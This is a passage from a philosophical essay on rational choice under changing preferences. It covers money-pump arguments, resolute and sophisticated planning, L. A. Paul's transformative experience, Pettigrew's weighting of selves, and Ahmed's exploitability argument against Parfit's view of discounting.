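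Gustafsson's principle against exploitation allows for this difference, because it compares what an agent gets with what it would have had by refusing all of an exploiter's offers. An agent that refuses the seller keeps its ticket and its money, whereas one that refuses the neighbour is left to deal with the theatre's exchange desk.

### Whether the free path was open

Calling the £15 a sure loss assumes that the agent could have kept the jazz ticket without paying. To do so, it would have had to refuse twice, once in the morning and once in the evening, and in the morning it could make only the first refusal.

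Hedden argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) that a person's only options at any time are the decisions she can make at that time. He thinks an option must be something she can do and believes to be under her control, and that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. In one of his examples, a hiker may be able to ford a swollen creek, but if she seriously doubts that she can, it would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing.

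His example of Professor Procrastinate is closer to the ticket case. The professor has been invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and never write it, which is what he expects he would do if he accepted. Hedden holds that he should decline. It can also seem that he should accept and write, but Hedden denies this because the professor cannot now settle by deciding that he will do both. The professor might still deserve criticism for lacking self-control, or for being pessimistic about himself without good evidence, but not for declining.

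If this is right, the agent did not have the option in the morning of keeping the ticket without paying. It could have decided to refuse both offers, but it expected to abandon that decision by evening, so the decision was worth only £30. Paying £15 was its best option. If it had expected to keep to the decision, the decision would have been worth £60 and paying would have been a mistake.

Gustafsson discusses a similar defence of agents with circular preferences, who also cannot make their later selves take the better path. He replies that he is criticising the agent's preferences, not its first choice, and that the agent cannot take the better path only because of those preferences. The reply is convincing when the agent has the faulty preferences all along. It is weaker here, because neither preferring jazz in the morning nor preferring opera in the evening is a fault. That leaves only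 the change to criticise, and whether the change is a fault is a separate dispute.

### When nobody sells protection

The ticket holder at least gets something for its £15. In other cases, each self's choice is best for it whatever the other self does, so predicting the other's choice does not change its own.

Hedden takes one such case from Derek Parfit. A left-wing Russian nobleman aged 20 knows he will be right-wing by 60, when he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. The young man wants to sign whether or not he will give later, since his gift will help the left if he doesn't and cancel out the later gift if he does. The older man has the same reasons for giving to the right. Between them they spend the whole inheritance on gifts that cancel out, although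 both would rather have kept the money.

The change can be much less dramatic than a political conversion. In an example by Dougherty, a patient dislikes risk and cares about future pain but not past pain. Her hospital has tossed a coin without telling her the result. If it landed heads, she will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. If it landed tails, she will have three hours on Thursday only. A drug will make her forget on Wednesday whether she had surgery the day before.

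On Monday she can take a pill that makes Thursday's surgery 29 minutes shorter if the coin landed heads and 31 minutes longer if it landed tails. She still faces five hours of pain if it landed heads or three if it landed tails, and the pill changes these to 4 hours 31 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. It halves the gap between the two outcomes and adds only a minute of pain on average, so she takes it.

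By Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday, and tails has become the worse result. She faces 31 minutes of pain if the coin landed heads and 3 hours 31 minutes if it landed tails. A second pill adds 30 minutes if it was heads and removes 30 if it was tails, so she takes that too. Together the two pills add one minute to Thursday's surgery however the coin landed. She could have predicted on Monday that she would take the second pill, but the first would still have narrowed the gap she cared about then.

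### A pump for people who plan ahead

Gustafsson has designed a money pump that works against foresight, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The dean could use it on the candidate whose preferences among the three contracts run in a circle. The candidate holds the contract for the full professorship, and the dean tells him in advance about three offers:

1. He can pay $20 to keep his contract and end the meeting.
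2. If he refuses, he can swap it for the associate post and end the meeting.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap it for the assistant post.

The candidate reasons backwards from the third offer, which he would accept because he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. So at the first offer he is choosing between the full professorship with $20 less and the associate post, and he pays the $20. He could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the loss to more than $1,000,000.

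Earlier pumps of this kind repeated offers that the agent had turned down. They worked only if the agent trusted itself to choose rationally even after it had chosen irrationally, and it is hard to see why it should. In the upfront version, the meeting ends as soon as the candidate accepts an offer, so he needs to trust himself only at points he could reach without a mistake. If he could reach the third offer without a mistake, he would accept it, which would make refusing the second offer a mistake. So he cannot get past the second offer without a mistake, and by the same reasoning he cannot get past the first.

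This pump requires preferences that are inconsistent at a single time. If the candidate's preferences were constant and properly ordered, working backwards through a finite series of offers could not lead to a sure loss, because each later self would choose what the first self wanted.

An agent whose preferences change over time can be exploited in the same way as one with circular preferences. In the morning, the ticket holder prefers free jazz to jazz with £15 less, and jazz with £15 less to opera with £10 less. In the evening, it prefers opera with £10 less to free jazz. Together these preferences form a circle, but the agent never holds all of them at once. Its £15 payment also ends the dealing immediately, so this is an upfront pump against an agent whose preferences are orderly at every moment.

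### A fair market that makes every self worse off

In Laibson's second example, nobody makes a profit from the agent. A sophisticated consumer with the same utility functions as before starts with 2.5 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1.5 for day 3. She can trade units between days one for one in a competitive market, and she ends up consuming 3 units on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3.

On day 1 she values her endowment at ln 2.5 + ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 1.5, or 1.466, and the final bundle at ln 3 + ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 1, or 1.445. The table gives the corresponding figures for her later selves, who count only what is left to consume. The last row shows what would happen if she made no trades on day 1.

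| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | Day 1 self | Day 2 self | Day 3 self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment (2.5, 2, 1.5) | 1.466 | 0.896 | 0.405 |
| What she consumes (3, 2, 1) | 1.445 | 0.693 | 0 |
| No trades on day 1 (2.5, 2.33, 1.17) | 1.417 | 0.924 | 0.154 |

All three selves rank the final bundle below the endowment. Her first self trades anyway because refusing would not preserve the endowment. Her day 2 self will divide whatever is left so that day 2 gets twice as much as day 3. If her first self leaves 3.5 units, the result is the last row, which she likes even less than the final bundle. If she leaves 3*x* units, she will consume 6 − 3*x* on day 1, 2*x* on day 2 and *x* on day 3. Her first self's utility is ln(6 − 3*x*) + ½ ln 2*x* + ½ ln *x*, which is highest when *x* = 1.

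The theorem about competitive markets still holds, since her goods are worth 6 units throughout and she consumes more on day 1 than she started with. She has suffered a sure loss only if the test is whether each of her selves ranks the outcome lower, not whether she loses goods.

She would do better if she could stop her day 2 self from trading. She would then choose (3, 1.5, 1.5), which her day 1 self values at 1.504. She would give up as much as 0.17 units for this guarantee, because (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), the bundle that the monopolist sold to her naive counterpart, is worth the same to her as (3, 2, 1).

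Laibson accepts that a market could solve the problem by selling commitments, but only if the contract covered many contingencies, the chance of a mistake was small (because irreversible contracts are risky), and no third party could undo it. The last condition is hard to meet in a competitive market, where plenty of people will be willing on day 2 to buy the agent's day 3 goods at the going rate.

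### Resolute choice

A resolute planner would avoid all these losses without paying anyone. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives the example of someone who wants to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break. She knows that after one episode she will want another, and she would rather watch none than two. If she is sophisticated, she watches none, although before, during and after the break she prefers one episode to none. She accepts a boring break to keep herself from watching two episodes. A resolute planner would watch one episode and go back to work.

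According to Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, thinks that making a plan obliges someone to carry it out only if the plan is a reasonable compromise from which all the selves who carry it out can profit. The ticket holder's plan to refuse both offers meets this condition, because it gives the morning self £60 and the evening self £40, while paying £15 would give them £45 and £25 respectively.

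But the plan passes only because someone is selling the cancellation. Without that offer, a sophisticated agent would make the evening swap, which its evening self values at £50. Keeping jazz would then cost the evening self £10, and it would get nothing in return from the compromise. Thoma suggests it is implausible that the case for resisting temptation depends on whether a costly way of avoiding it is available.

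She also doubts that an agent's selves can cooperate in the way McClennen needs. If they are like separate people, the evening self never agreed to the plan, like a farmer whose neighbour harvests half his field uninvited and then expects help in return. If they are one person who has changed their mind, the old preferences seem to lapse, just as a farmer who promised to help a neighbour has no reason to insist once the neighbour wants to work alone.

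David Gauthier defends resolve differently, by judging methods of deliberation instead of single acts. Under his method, the agent carries out a resolution if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one. In the evening, the agent can see that without its resolution it would have paid the £15 and would now be at £25. Keeping jazz gives it £40, so it keeps jazz. Thoma objects that the agent's standard for judging methods has changed too. By its evening values, the best method would have been to refuse to pay in the morning and then make the swap, which would have left it at £50.

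Gustafsson asks, more basically, how a resolute agent comes to refuse an offer it prefers to accept. He thinks an agent that acts against its own preference is irrational, because its preferences already take account of everything it cares about. Defenders of resolute choice reply that keeping to the plan is still better than never having planned. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies when the agent has to act, because the only alternative to jazz is then opera for £10.

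Making the plan might change what the agent will prefer. The agent then escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable, which Gustafsson counts as a victory for the money-pump argument. This escape is not available in the ticket example, since the change in taste is unavoidable. Alternatively, making the plan might leave the agent unable to accept the swap. But people can usually depart from their plans, and if the agent can bind itself to the plan, that is an extra option which may have a price, such as the £15.

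The most promising answer is for the agent to care about keeping to its plans. If it values this at more than £10, it will refuse the evening swap, though the threshold rises to £19 if the seller cuts his fee to £1. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake, partly because the agent in his pumps wanted, even when it made the plan, to take the later trade if it got that far. This reason does not apply to the ticket holder, whose morning self wanted the evening self to keep jazz. The case for keeping to a plan is therefore stronger when tastes change than when preferences are circular.

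His other reason is that a past decision gives no reason to act now, and this applies equally to both. But people do care about honouring what they used to want, and it seems harsh to call them irrational for it. Thoma's middle position, which I think is right, is that agents are allowed to have this concern but not required to. An agent that has it is a sophisticated planner that cares about one more thing.

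### Binding, resolve and bargaining

Rabinowicz argues that only agents who make their decisions one at a time can be exploited. If the ticket holder could decide on both offers together, it would refuse both. He admits that this is difficult over long periods, because an agent may not be able to control its choices far enough ahead and making them all together is laborious.

The usual substitute is to bind oneself, which need not cost £15. The agent could leave £25 with a friend, who will return it after the show only if the agent still has its jazz ticket. In the evening, swapping would then be worth £60 − £10 − £25 = £25, and keeping jazz would be worth £40 with the deposit returned. The agent therefore keeps jazz and pays nothing. This requires a friend who will ignore the evening self's pleas. It also carries a risk, because if the band cancelled at noon, even the morning self would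 want the swap, but swapping would forfeit the £25.

The agent can rely on resolve without a friend's help, but doing so is risky. If it refuses to pay the £15, it gets £60 by its morning values if its resolve holds and £30 if it fails. Paying guarantees £45, so the agent should rely on resolve only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that it will hold. If it does hold, the evening self gives up a swap that would have made it £10 better off.

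Bargaining requires an outcome that both selves prefer and a way to hold the later self to the deal. The nobleman's two selves both want to keep the inheritance, but if the young man just doesn't sign, the older man will still give $50,000 to the right. The young man could instead sign a contract that gives $50,000 to the left only if he later gives to the right. The older man would then know that the contract would cancel out any gift he made, so he would give nothing and keep the $100,000.

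## Transformative experiences and choosing for future selves

The Russian nobleman can write a contract that restrains his older self because he knows at 20 what he will want at 60. Every sophisticated planner described so far has had a similar forecast, but some of the largest changes in people's lives are hard to forecast. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed these changes in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which she summarised in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019).

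Paul's first example is an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it, but one of them, an old friend, explains that only a vampire can understand what the life is worth. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences. A *transformative experience* does both. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably changes only what a person knows, while having a first child, emigrating or joining the army may also change what she wants.

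### Two problems for rational choice

Paul's first problem is about knowledge. As Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reconstructs it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person chooses rationally by working out the expected value of each option and taking the option with the highest.
2. To do this, she needs to know how much she would value each possible outcome.
3. Part of that value, the *subjective value*, depends on what the outcome would be like to live through. In choices such as whether to have a child, this part could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else.
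4. She can find the subjective value only by imagining herself living through the outcome.
5. She cannot do this for a kind of experience she has never had.
6. So she cannot rationally decide whether to have a first child by asking what it would be like.

The first step makes rationality depend on how a person reasons as well as on what she picks. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who takes an umbrella when he should, but only because he follows a rule of dressing as much like Mary Poppins as possible. If rationality depended only on picking the best option, he would be rational, and so would a prospective parent who guessed right. Paul's argument is about people who want to reason their way to an answer.

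Her second problem would remain even if people knew exactly what every experience was like. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* describes someone who values time with friends more than time with family. If he adopts a child, he will spend much more time with family and come to value it more. By his present values he should not adopt, and if he doesn't, he will continue to think that was the right choice. If he does adopt, he will think he was right to. Expected utility theory does not specify whether he should decide by his present values or by those he would have after adopting.

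Either problem can arise without the other. A woman from a family of police officers might know well what the job is like and still expect it to change her values, as Aneri does. Someone trying Vegemite for the first time doesn't know how it will taste, but she will judge it by the same standards before and after. Only a change in values gives a seller two conflicting sets of values to exploit, though not knowing what an experience will be like makes it harder for the agent to foresee the conflict.

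### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul answers the first problem by saying that people can decide by asking how much they want to find out what an experience is like. A person who has never eaten durian can't tell whether she would love it or hate it, but she can tell whether she wants to discover how it tastes. Similarly, a couple could have a child because they want to discover what being parents is like and who they would become.

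Few philosophers have accepted this answer. Pettigrew points out that discovering the taste of durian and eating durian have the same outcomes, so their value is still unknown under the new description. The answer works only if the person ignores everything she cares about except novelty, and she could just as well ignore everything except moral or aesthetic value. Villiger reports two further objections. If an unknown subjective value can outweigh everything a person does know, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. And a wish to discover things does not help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and entering a monastery.

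The answer also fits badly with Paul's own demand that we make such choices authentically, which she says requires us to "take our own reasons, values, and motives into account". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, choosing for discovery is supposed to pass this test because the desire to discover is the person's own. But it is only one of the person's desires, and someone who has a child out of curiosity has set aside most of her reasons, including any concern for the child.

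### Learning from other people

Several critics reject the fifth step, that people cannot imagine a kind of experience they have never had. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could imagine it by building on experience of babysitting. Paul replies that if a person already knows this much, having a child will not be epistemically transformative for her. This reply saves the argument but means that it applies to fewer cases. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) thinks that experiences meeting Paul's strict definition are very rare. Gaining a new sense, such as sight, is a more convincing example than parenthood.

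Others reject the fourth step, that a person can learn an outcome's value only by imagining it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. Looking is plainly rational, because a person can learn from testimony that an experience is good without learning what it is like.

Real testimony is more mixed, so Pettigrew proposes that people treat their own utilities as uncertain too. Suppose 30 per cent of parents value being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3, and 10 per cent at 10. Someone with no other evidence can use these percentages as probabilities for his own utility. His expected utility of becoming a parent is then 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If he values staying childless at 0, he should stay childless, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad of the experience.

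Paul objects that this would alienate him from his decision, because he would be following a survey instead of his own values. Pettigrew replies that the survey matters only as evidence about those values. If he learned that the people in it had completely different tastes from his in every other area, he would stop relying on it, whereas someone who deferred to the majority would keep relying on it. This reply seems right, because learning from other people what one is likely to want is different from deferring to them about it.

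Sarah Moss raises another objection, that people should act only on what they know. Statistics about parents in general do not give a man knowledge about himself if he cannot rule out that adoptive parents, or parents with as few relatives nearby as he has, would answer differently. Pettigrew points out that the same doubt arises for a doctor with a treatment that cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial, because her patient may also belong to some unusual group. If the objection succeeds, it applies to acting on statistics generally, not just to decisions about transformative experiences.

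A more technical difficulty is that the calculation puts all the possible utilities on one scale. Suppose a woman values staying childless at 3. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would value being a parent at 2, and a 60 per cent chance that she would value it at 4. The expected utility of having a child is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so she should have one. But a person's preferences do not determine the unit used to measure them. Doubling the unit for the second possibility, while keeping childlessness at 3, would lower the value of being a parent from 4 to 3.5. The expected utility of having a child would then be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.9, and she should stay childless.

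Money solved this problem in the ticket examples because the agent valued each pound equally before and after its tastes changed. Without a common measure, the first step is to assign numbers to each set of preferences separately. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes the usual method, which Pettigrew adopts. Suppose a person values the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5. Randell objects that people sometimes value the risk itself. A mountaineer would not get the same thing from a climb without danger, so her attitude to gambles does not show how much she values the climb. Even where the method works, one self's scale must still be matched to another's. Pettigrew thinks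 this is possible, but Paul doubts it.

An agent that always acts on its present preferences will pay for both swaps in the opera and jazz pump if it does not look ahead. According to Villiger, Yoaav Isaacs defends using only present preferences. Isaacs holds that transformative experiences do not affect standard decision theory because it never requires consulting any other preferences, and that they are just choices with a lot of uncertainty. That may be correct as an account of the standard theory, but it does not protect such an agent from the pump.

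### What the seller knows

Looking ahead does not help an agent whose forecast is wrong. Suppose a woman expecting her first child has a voucher for a weekend at a farm park next summer. She values it at £40, and would value a ticket for a music festival that weekend at £60. A dealer charges £10 to swap either for the other. He has sold to hundreds of new parents and knows that nine in ten come to value the farm park at £60 and the festival at £40. She thinks her own chance of changing this way is only 20 per cent.

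She works backwards correctly. If she takes the festival ticket and her values don't change, she will have £60 − £10 = £50 worth by her present values. If they change, she will swap back and end up with the voucher and £20 less, worth £20 by her present values. By her own probabilities, swapping is worth 0.8 × £50 + 0.2 × £20 = £44, compared with £40 for keeping the voucher, so she swaps. By the dealer's probabilities, swapping is worth 0.1 × £50 + 0.9 × £20 = £23. She should refuse if she thinks her chance of changing is more than one in three.

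She will probably lose £20, but neither her preferences nor her reasoning is at fault. The dealer has broken the condition that an exploiter must know no more than the victim, like an antiques dealer who recognises a valuable vase at a jumble sale. The loss is also not a sure one, since she might have been the one parent in ten who still preferred the festival.

How often people are in her position is partly an empirical question. Mathony and Messerli (2024), in *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting*, compared studies in which people predicted how events would make them feel. People overestimated how much transformative experiences would affect their happiness, but by about as much as they did for ordinary events. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences are uniquely hard to foresee. It is less reassuring about planning, because people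 still mispredicted the effects of both kinds of event, and a planner also needs to predict what she will choose. Someone might predict her happiness accurately but fail to foresee that she will no longer care about music festivals.

The dealer could remove her disadvantage by telling her what he knows. She can work backwards without knowing what having a child is like, because she only has to predict her later choices, and figures about other parents can help with that. So Paul's first problem does not make people exploitable as long as they are willing to learn from others. Someone who predicted her future only by imagining it, and ignored what had happened to nine parents in ten, could lose her £20 even to a dealer who had told her everything he knew. Paul thinks people should gather such evidence before they decide, though she denies that they can learn from it what the experience would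 be like for them.

In practice the dealer has little reason to be frank, and other advisers may also have an interest in the choice. Vampires may be dishonest, and Paul adds that becoming vampires may have twisted what they want. Their enthusiasm is still good evidence that people who become vampires don't want to change back. That makes the change adaptive, so nobody could charge them for returning to their old lives even if returning were possible. The same is true of most parents. A seller has to profit from other things, such as weekend tickets, whose value to someone changes when they become a parent.

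People can also improve their forecasts by changing gradually. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended making big decisions in small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. This gives a person evidence about how her values are changing before she commits. But if a seller charges a fee for taking each step and for reversing it, small steps also give the seller more chances to trade with her.

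### Averaging over selves

A perfect forecast would still leave Paul's second problem, which is whose values should count. Pettigrew proposes that a person should give some weight to the values she has had, has now and will have. The value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × [α₁U₁(*a*, *s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*a*, *s*)]

Here *s* is a complete way things might go, including how her values develop, and P(*s*) is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she does *a*. U₁ to Uₙ are her utilities at different times, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to one.

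The formula averages her utilities but uses only her present beliefs. Pettigrew explains this by comparing her to someone who chooses on behalf of a group. The other members can complain if she relies only on her own values, but not if she relies on her own well-informed beliefs, because everyone wants those beliefs to be true.

How finely she describes the possibilities also matters. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura is 75 per cent confident that it is a biography of the president, which she would value at 3 and Noni at −5. Noni is 75 per cent confident that it is a political drama set in the city, which she would value at 3 and Maura at −5. Each therefore values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. But whichever film it is, one of them will value it at 3 and the other at −5, an average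 of −1. They agree on going only because they disagree about both which film it is likely to be and which they would enjoy. Pettigrew concludes that a person averaging over her selves should describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of them cares about.

He uses the following figures for Aneri. Each number is how much she values a job at that time in her life, if it is the job she takes.

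| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Conservation work scores 6 whatever the weights. If her future self has weight *w*, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*, so she should join the police if *w* is more than one-quarter. With equal weights, *w* is one-third and police work scores about 7.3, so she should join. These figures assume that she will come to love police work. If it would score only 6.5 by her later values instead of 18, slightly more than conservation scores by her present ones, she should join only if *w* is more than about 89 per cent.

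The weights therefore decide the case, and Pettigrew lets them depend on how closely a person is connected to each of her other selves. Two selves are closely connected if they share many memories, beliefs and values. He supports this with a version of Derek Parfit's story about the nobleman, in which a young socialist signs a document giving away his inheritance and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Normally a person can release someone from a promise made to him, but when the husband asks her years later to cancel the document, it seems she should still refuse. Parfit's explanation is that the older man has changed so much that the promise is no longer his to cancel.

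If a later self's values get less weight the further they are from present values, the later self also can't determine the decision just by wanting something very badly. Suppose the retired Fernando would hate giving to charity far more than the present Fernando likes it. If the weight were fixed, a strong enough hatred would always decide the matter. Under Pettigrew's proposal, a stronger hatred puts the retired Fernando's values further from the present Fernando's, so they get less weight.

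But Pettigrew recognised in his earlier paper that this has an unattractive side. A man who decides not to adopt because he gives little weight to the values he would have as a father seems prejudiced in favour of the values he happens to have now. Asking which values he would like to have may not help, because his answer can change too. He may now be glad that he puts friends first, and after adopting be glad that he puts family first.

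Paul also objects to the whole approach of averaging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it treats a person's future selves as other people with claims on her, whereas Paul's question was how a person should choose a future for herself.

### When the weights move with the present

Averaging does not stop preferences from reversing if people give extra weight to their current self, as most presumably would. Pettigrew imagines Aneri a few days into her police training, when she still prefers a future with some independence at work. Once she has adopted her colleagues' values, she gives those values the most weight and prefers a future with less independence. She would pay a little for the first future and later pay again to switch to the second.

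The ticket example shows how much money an agent can lose. Suppose it values jazz at £60 and opera at £40 in the morning, and the reverse in the evening. If it gives its current self a weight of 0.7 and its other self 0.3, then in the morning jazz is worth 0.7 × £60 + 0.3 × £40 = £54 and opera is worth £46. In the evening the figures are reversed. The agent will pay anything under £8 for each swap, so a seller can take almost £16 over the two swaps. If the agent gave its current self all the weight, the seller could take almost £40.

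In general, if the tickets differ by £*d* and the current self has weight *w*, the agent will pay up to (2*w* − 1) × £*d* for each swap. Its possible loss shrinks steadily as the weights become more equal and reaches zero when *w* is one-half, because the agent is then indifferent between the tickets both in the morning and in the evening.

If the change is unavoidable, looking ahead does not reduce these amounts, because the seller can still charge for withdrawing an evening offer.

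Equal weights prevent the pump because they don't change over time. Other constant weights would also prevent it. If the morning self had a weight of 0.7 all day, the agent would still prefer jazz in the evening and refuse to swap. But giving one self more weight than the rest for a whole lifetime is hard to justify, and Pettigrew thinks equal weights are the only constant weights with a principled basis. A person who uses equal weights may still change her mind when she learns more about her later values, but a seller who knows no more than she does can't plan trades to exploit that.

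### What equal weights cost

One drawback of equal weights is that people may feel that their decisions are not their own. If a woman of 30 counts one self for each year from 20 to 80, her present self has a weight of 1/61, or less than 2 per cent. Most of the other selves share few of her memories, and many may share few of her values.

Pettigrew compares this to a familiar complaint about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever is best for everyone, counting each person equally. Bernard Williams discussed a partly fictional Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti because his art matters more to him than the demands of morality. Many readers reply that Gauguin is being self-indulgent and that morality requires people to look beyond their own concerns. Pettigrew thinks no similar reply works here, because a woman deciding how to live her own life does nothing immoral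 by caring more about her present values than about those she will have at 80.

Another problem with giving past, present and future selves equal weight is what Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Stoics advised people who could not change the world to change their desires instead. Equal weights can make this compulsory. Suppose someone lives under an oppressive regime, and her past and present selves value her life there at 2. She could campaign for reform, which would make life a little better, and all three of her selves would value the result at 4. Or she could learn to approve of the regime, and her future self would value life under it at 9. Campaigning has an average value of 4, while learning to approve has an average of (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.3. Under equal weighting, she should therefore learn to approve of the regime, even though she could have improved things.

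Pettigrew finds this intolerable. One could give no weight to selves with monstrous values, but that would not deal with milder cases. For example, if a painter learns to love advertising because it is easier to succeed in, her friends might reasonably think she has sold out.

The Stoic objection also shows that equal weights do not protect an agent from every seller. Suppose an agent has an opera ticket that it values at £40, and a seller offers a session that will make it value the same ticket at £100 by evening. If the agent gives its morning and evening selves equal weight, the ticket is worth £40 without the session and £70 with it, so it will pay up to £30. If it pays £25, it ends up with the same ticket and £25 less. That outcome is worth £15 by its morning values and £75 by its evening values, whereas declining the session would have been worth £40 and £100 respectively. The agent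 therefore does worse by both sets of values, which is a sure loss by the strictest of the three measures.

The payment looks worthwhile only if each self's satisfaction is measured by its own values, since the evening self is then at £75 instead of £40. Unlike the agent that paid for a session because it wished it loved opera, this one has no wish to change and pays only because its rule counts a future self's satisfaction as a gain.

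Pettigrew's remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. This reduces the incentive to adopt easily satisfied values, but it also brings back weights that change whenever the agent's present values change. If the agent gives its evening self a weight of 0.3, it will pay at most £18 for the session that makes it love opera. With the same weights, a seller of opera and jazz tickets can take almost £16 from it in two swaps. Pettigrew accepts this because he denies that exploitability alone makes someone irrational.

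## Whether being exploitable is irrational

Pettigrew claims that being exploitable does not make a person irrational, in answer to an argument about how far people may favour their near future over their distant future. Most people much prefer good things sooner and bad things later. They would rather ride a rollercoaster tomorrow than next year, and they put off painful surgery if they can. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates attributes this preference to an illusion like the one that makes distant objects look small. Many later philosophers have agreed that a date is no reason to prefer one pleasure to another, just as you have no reason to prefer a £10 note in your right hand to one in your left.

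Suppose someone would take one block of chocolate today over two in a week, and every block is worth the same to her. The risk of dying first explains only a little of a preference like this. As Pettigrew points out, if that risk were her only reason, she would have to think she had about a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

Derek Parfit offered a better defence, which uses the same idea of connected selves that Pettigrew uses to set his weights. A person's connections to her future selves weaken over time, and the date matters only for that reason. She is more closely connected to tomorrow's self than to her self in thirty years, so she may care more about tomorrow's self, just as she may care more about a close friend's pleasure than about a stranger's.

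### Ahmed's argument against Parfit

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that anyone who follows Parfit is exploitable. His argument relies on three conditions, which are easiest to state for a hypothetical Alice who cares only about how much chocolate she eats and when.

- *Stationarity*: her attitude to a given wait is the same whatever today's date is. If on Monday she is indifferent between one block that day and two on Tuesday, then on Tuesday she is indifferent between one block that day and two on Wednesday.
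- *Delay consistency*: at any one moment, a delay of a given length matters equally whenever it starts. If she is now indifferent between one block next Monday and two next Tuesday, she is also indifferent between one block on 12 February 2048 and two on the 13th.
- *Time consistency*: her rate of exchange between two fixed dates stays the same as they approach. If on Monday she would swap one block on Thursday for two on Friday, she would still do so on Tuesday.

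Anyone who violates time consistency is exploitable. If Alice satisfies stationarity, she is time-consistent exactly when she is delay-consistent, so she is exploitable if and only if she violates delay consistency. She can satisfy all three conditions only by discounting exponentially, at one rate throughout her life. Callender (2022) describes exponential discounting as the usual standard of rationality in this area.

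Ahmed noticed that connections between selves fade at different rates. The memory of scratching one's nose is gone in minutes, while the memory of a friend's news may last for years. A person therefore loses many connections to her present self over the next hour, but hardly any over an hour that starts a year from now, because by then only the durable ones are left.

Suppose Alice's connection to her later selves consists half of everyday memories and half of character traits that last. Half of the remaining memories fade each day, so her connection to her later self is 75 per cent after one day, 62.5 per cent after two and 56.25 per cent after three. If she discounts future goods in proportion to this connection, then on Monday she values a gram of chocolate on Thursday as much as 0.9 grams on Wednesday. On Tuesday she values it only as much as 0.83 grams on Wednesday. A trader who knows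 this makes her two offers.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice starts with | 200 g | 200 g |
| After Monday's trade (88 g of Wednesday's for 100 g more on Thursday) | 112 g | 300 g |
| After Tuesday's trade (102 g of Thursday's for 86 g more on Wednesday) | 198 g | 198 g |

Each trade is good by her values that day, but together they leave her with less chocolate on both days. Foresight doesn't protect her if the trader, like Skyrms's bookie, will return on Tuesday regardless, because accepting both offers is then slightly better by her Monday values than accepting only Tuesday's.

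As Pettigrew sets it out, Ahmed's argument has four premises:

1. Rationality requires stationarity.
2. Everyone who discounts as Parfit recommends violates delay consistency.
3. Anyone who satisfies stationarity but violates delay consistency is exploitable.
4. Anyone who is exploitable is irrational.

It follows that everyone who discounts as Parfit recommends is irrational. Ahmed defends stationarity by asking why how much Alice now cares about her future should depend on how long she has already lived. Pettigrew thinks Parfit's view provides an answer. If 1 March is an ordinary day, Alice will have forgotten most of it by the 2nd, but if her first child is born on 1 September, she will still remember that day vividly on the 2nd. She is more closely connected to her next-day self in September than in March, so she may reasonably discount the next day less.

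Parfit's view still faces the objection. If Alice became more patient at exactly the right pace, her rate of exchange between Wednesday and Thursday would stay constant and nobody could exploit her, but nothing about memories and character traits makes that happen. And some people's days are all alike. Pettigrew therefore repairs the argument by replacing the first two premises with a weaker one, that *some* people who discount as Parfit recommends satisfy stationarity and violate delay consistency. The conclusion is then that some of them are irrational. He accepts the repaired argument except for the step from being exploitable to being irrational.

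Economists rely heavily on the inference from exploitability to irrationality. Pettigrew observes that they could have condemned discounting as Socrates did, as a preference with no good reason behind it, but don't, because they agree with Hume that reason cannot criticise what people ultimately want. They can then object to a set of preferences only because it leads people to lose things they themselves want.

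### Losing choices and losing dispositions

Pettigrew begins his reply with the rule against taking a dominated option, which applies to choices rather than preferences. Someone whose preferences would lead her to take a dominated option in some situation has not yet taken it, and may never face that situation. Her preferences themselves would be dominated only if other preferences served her at least as well in every decision problem and better in some. Pettigrew argues that no preferences are dominated in this way.

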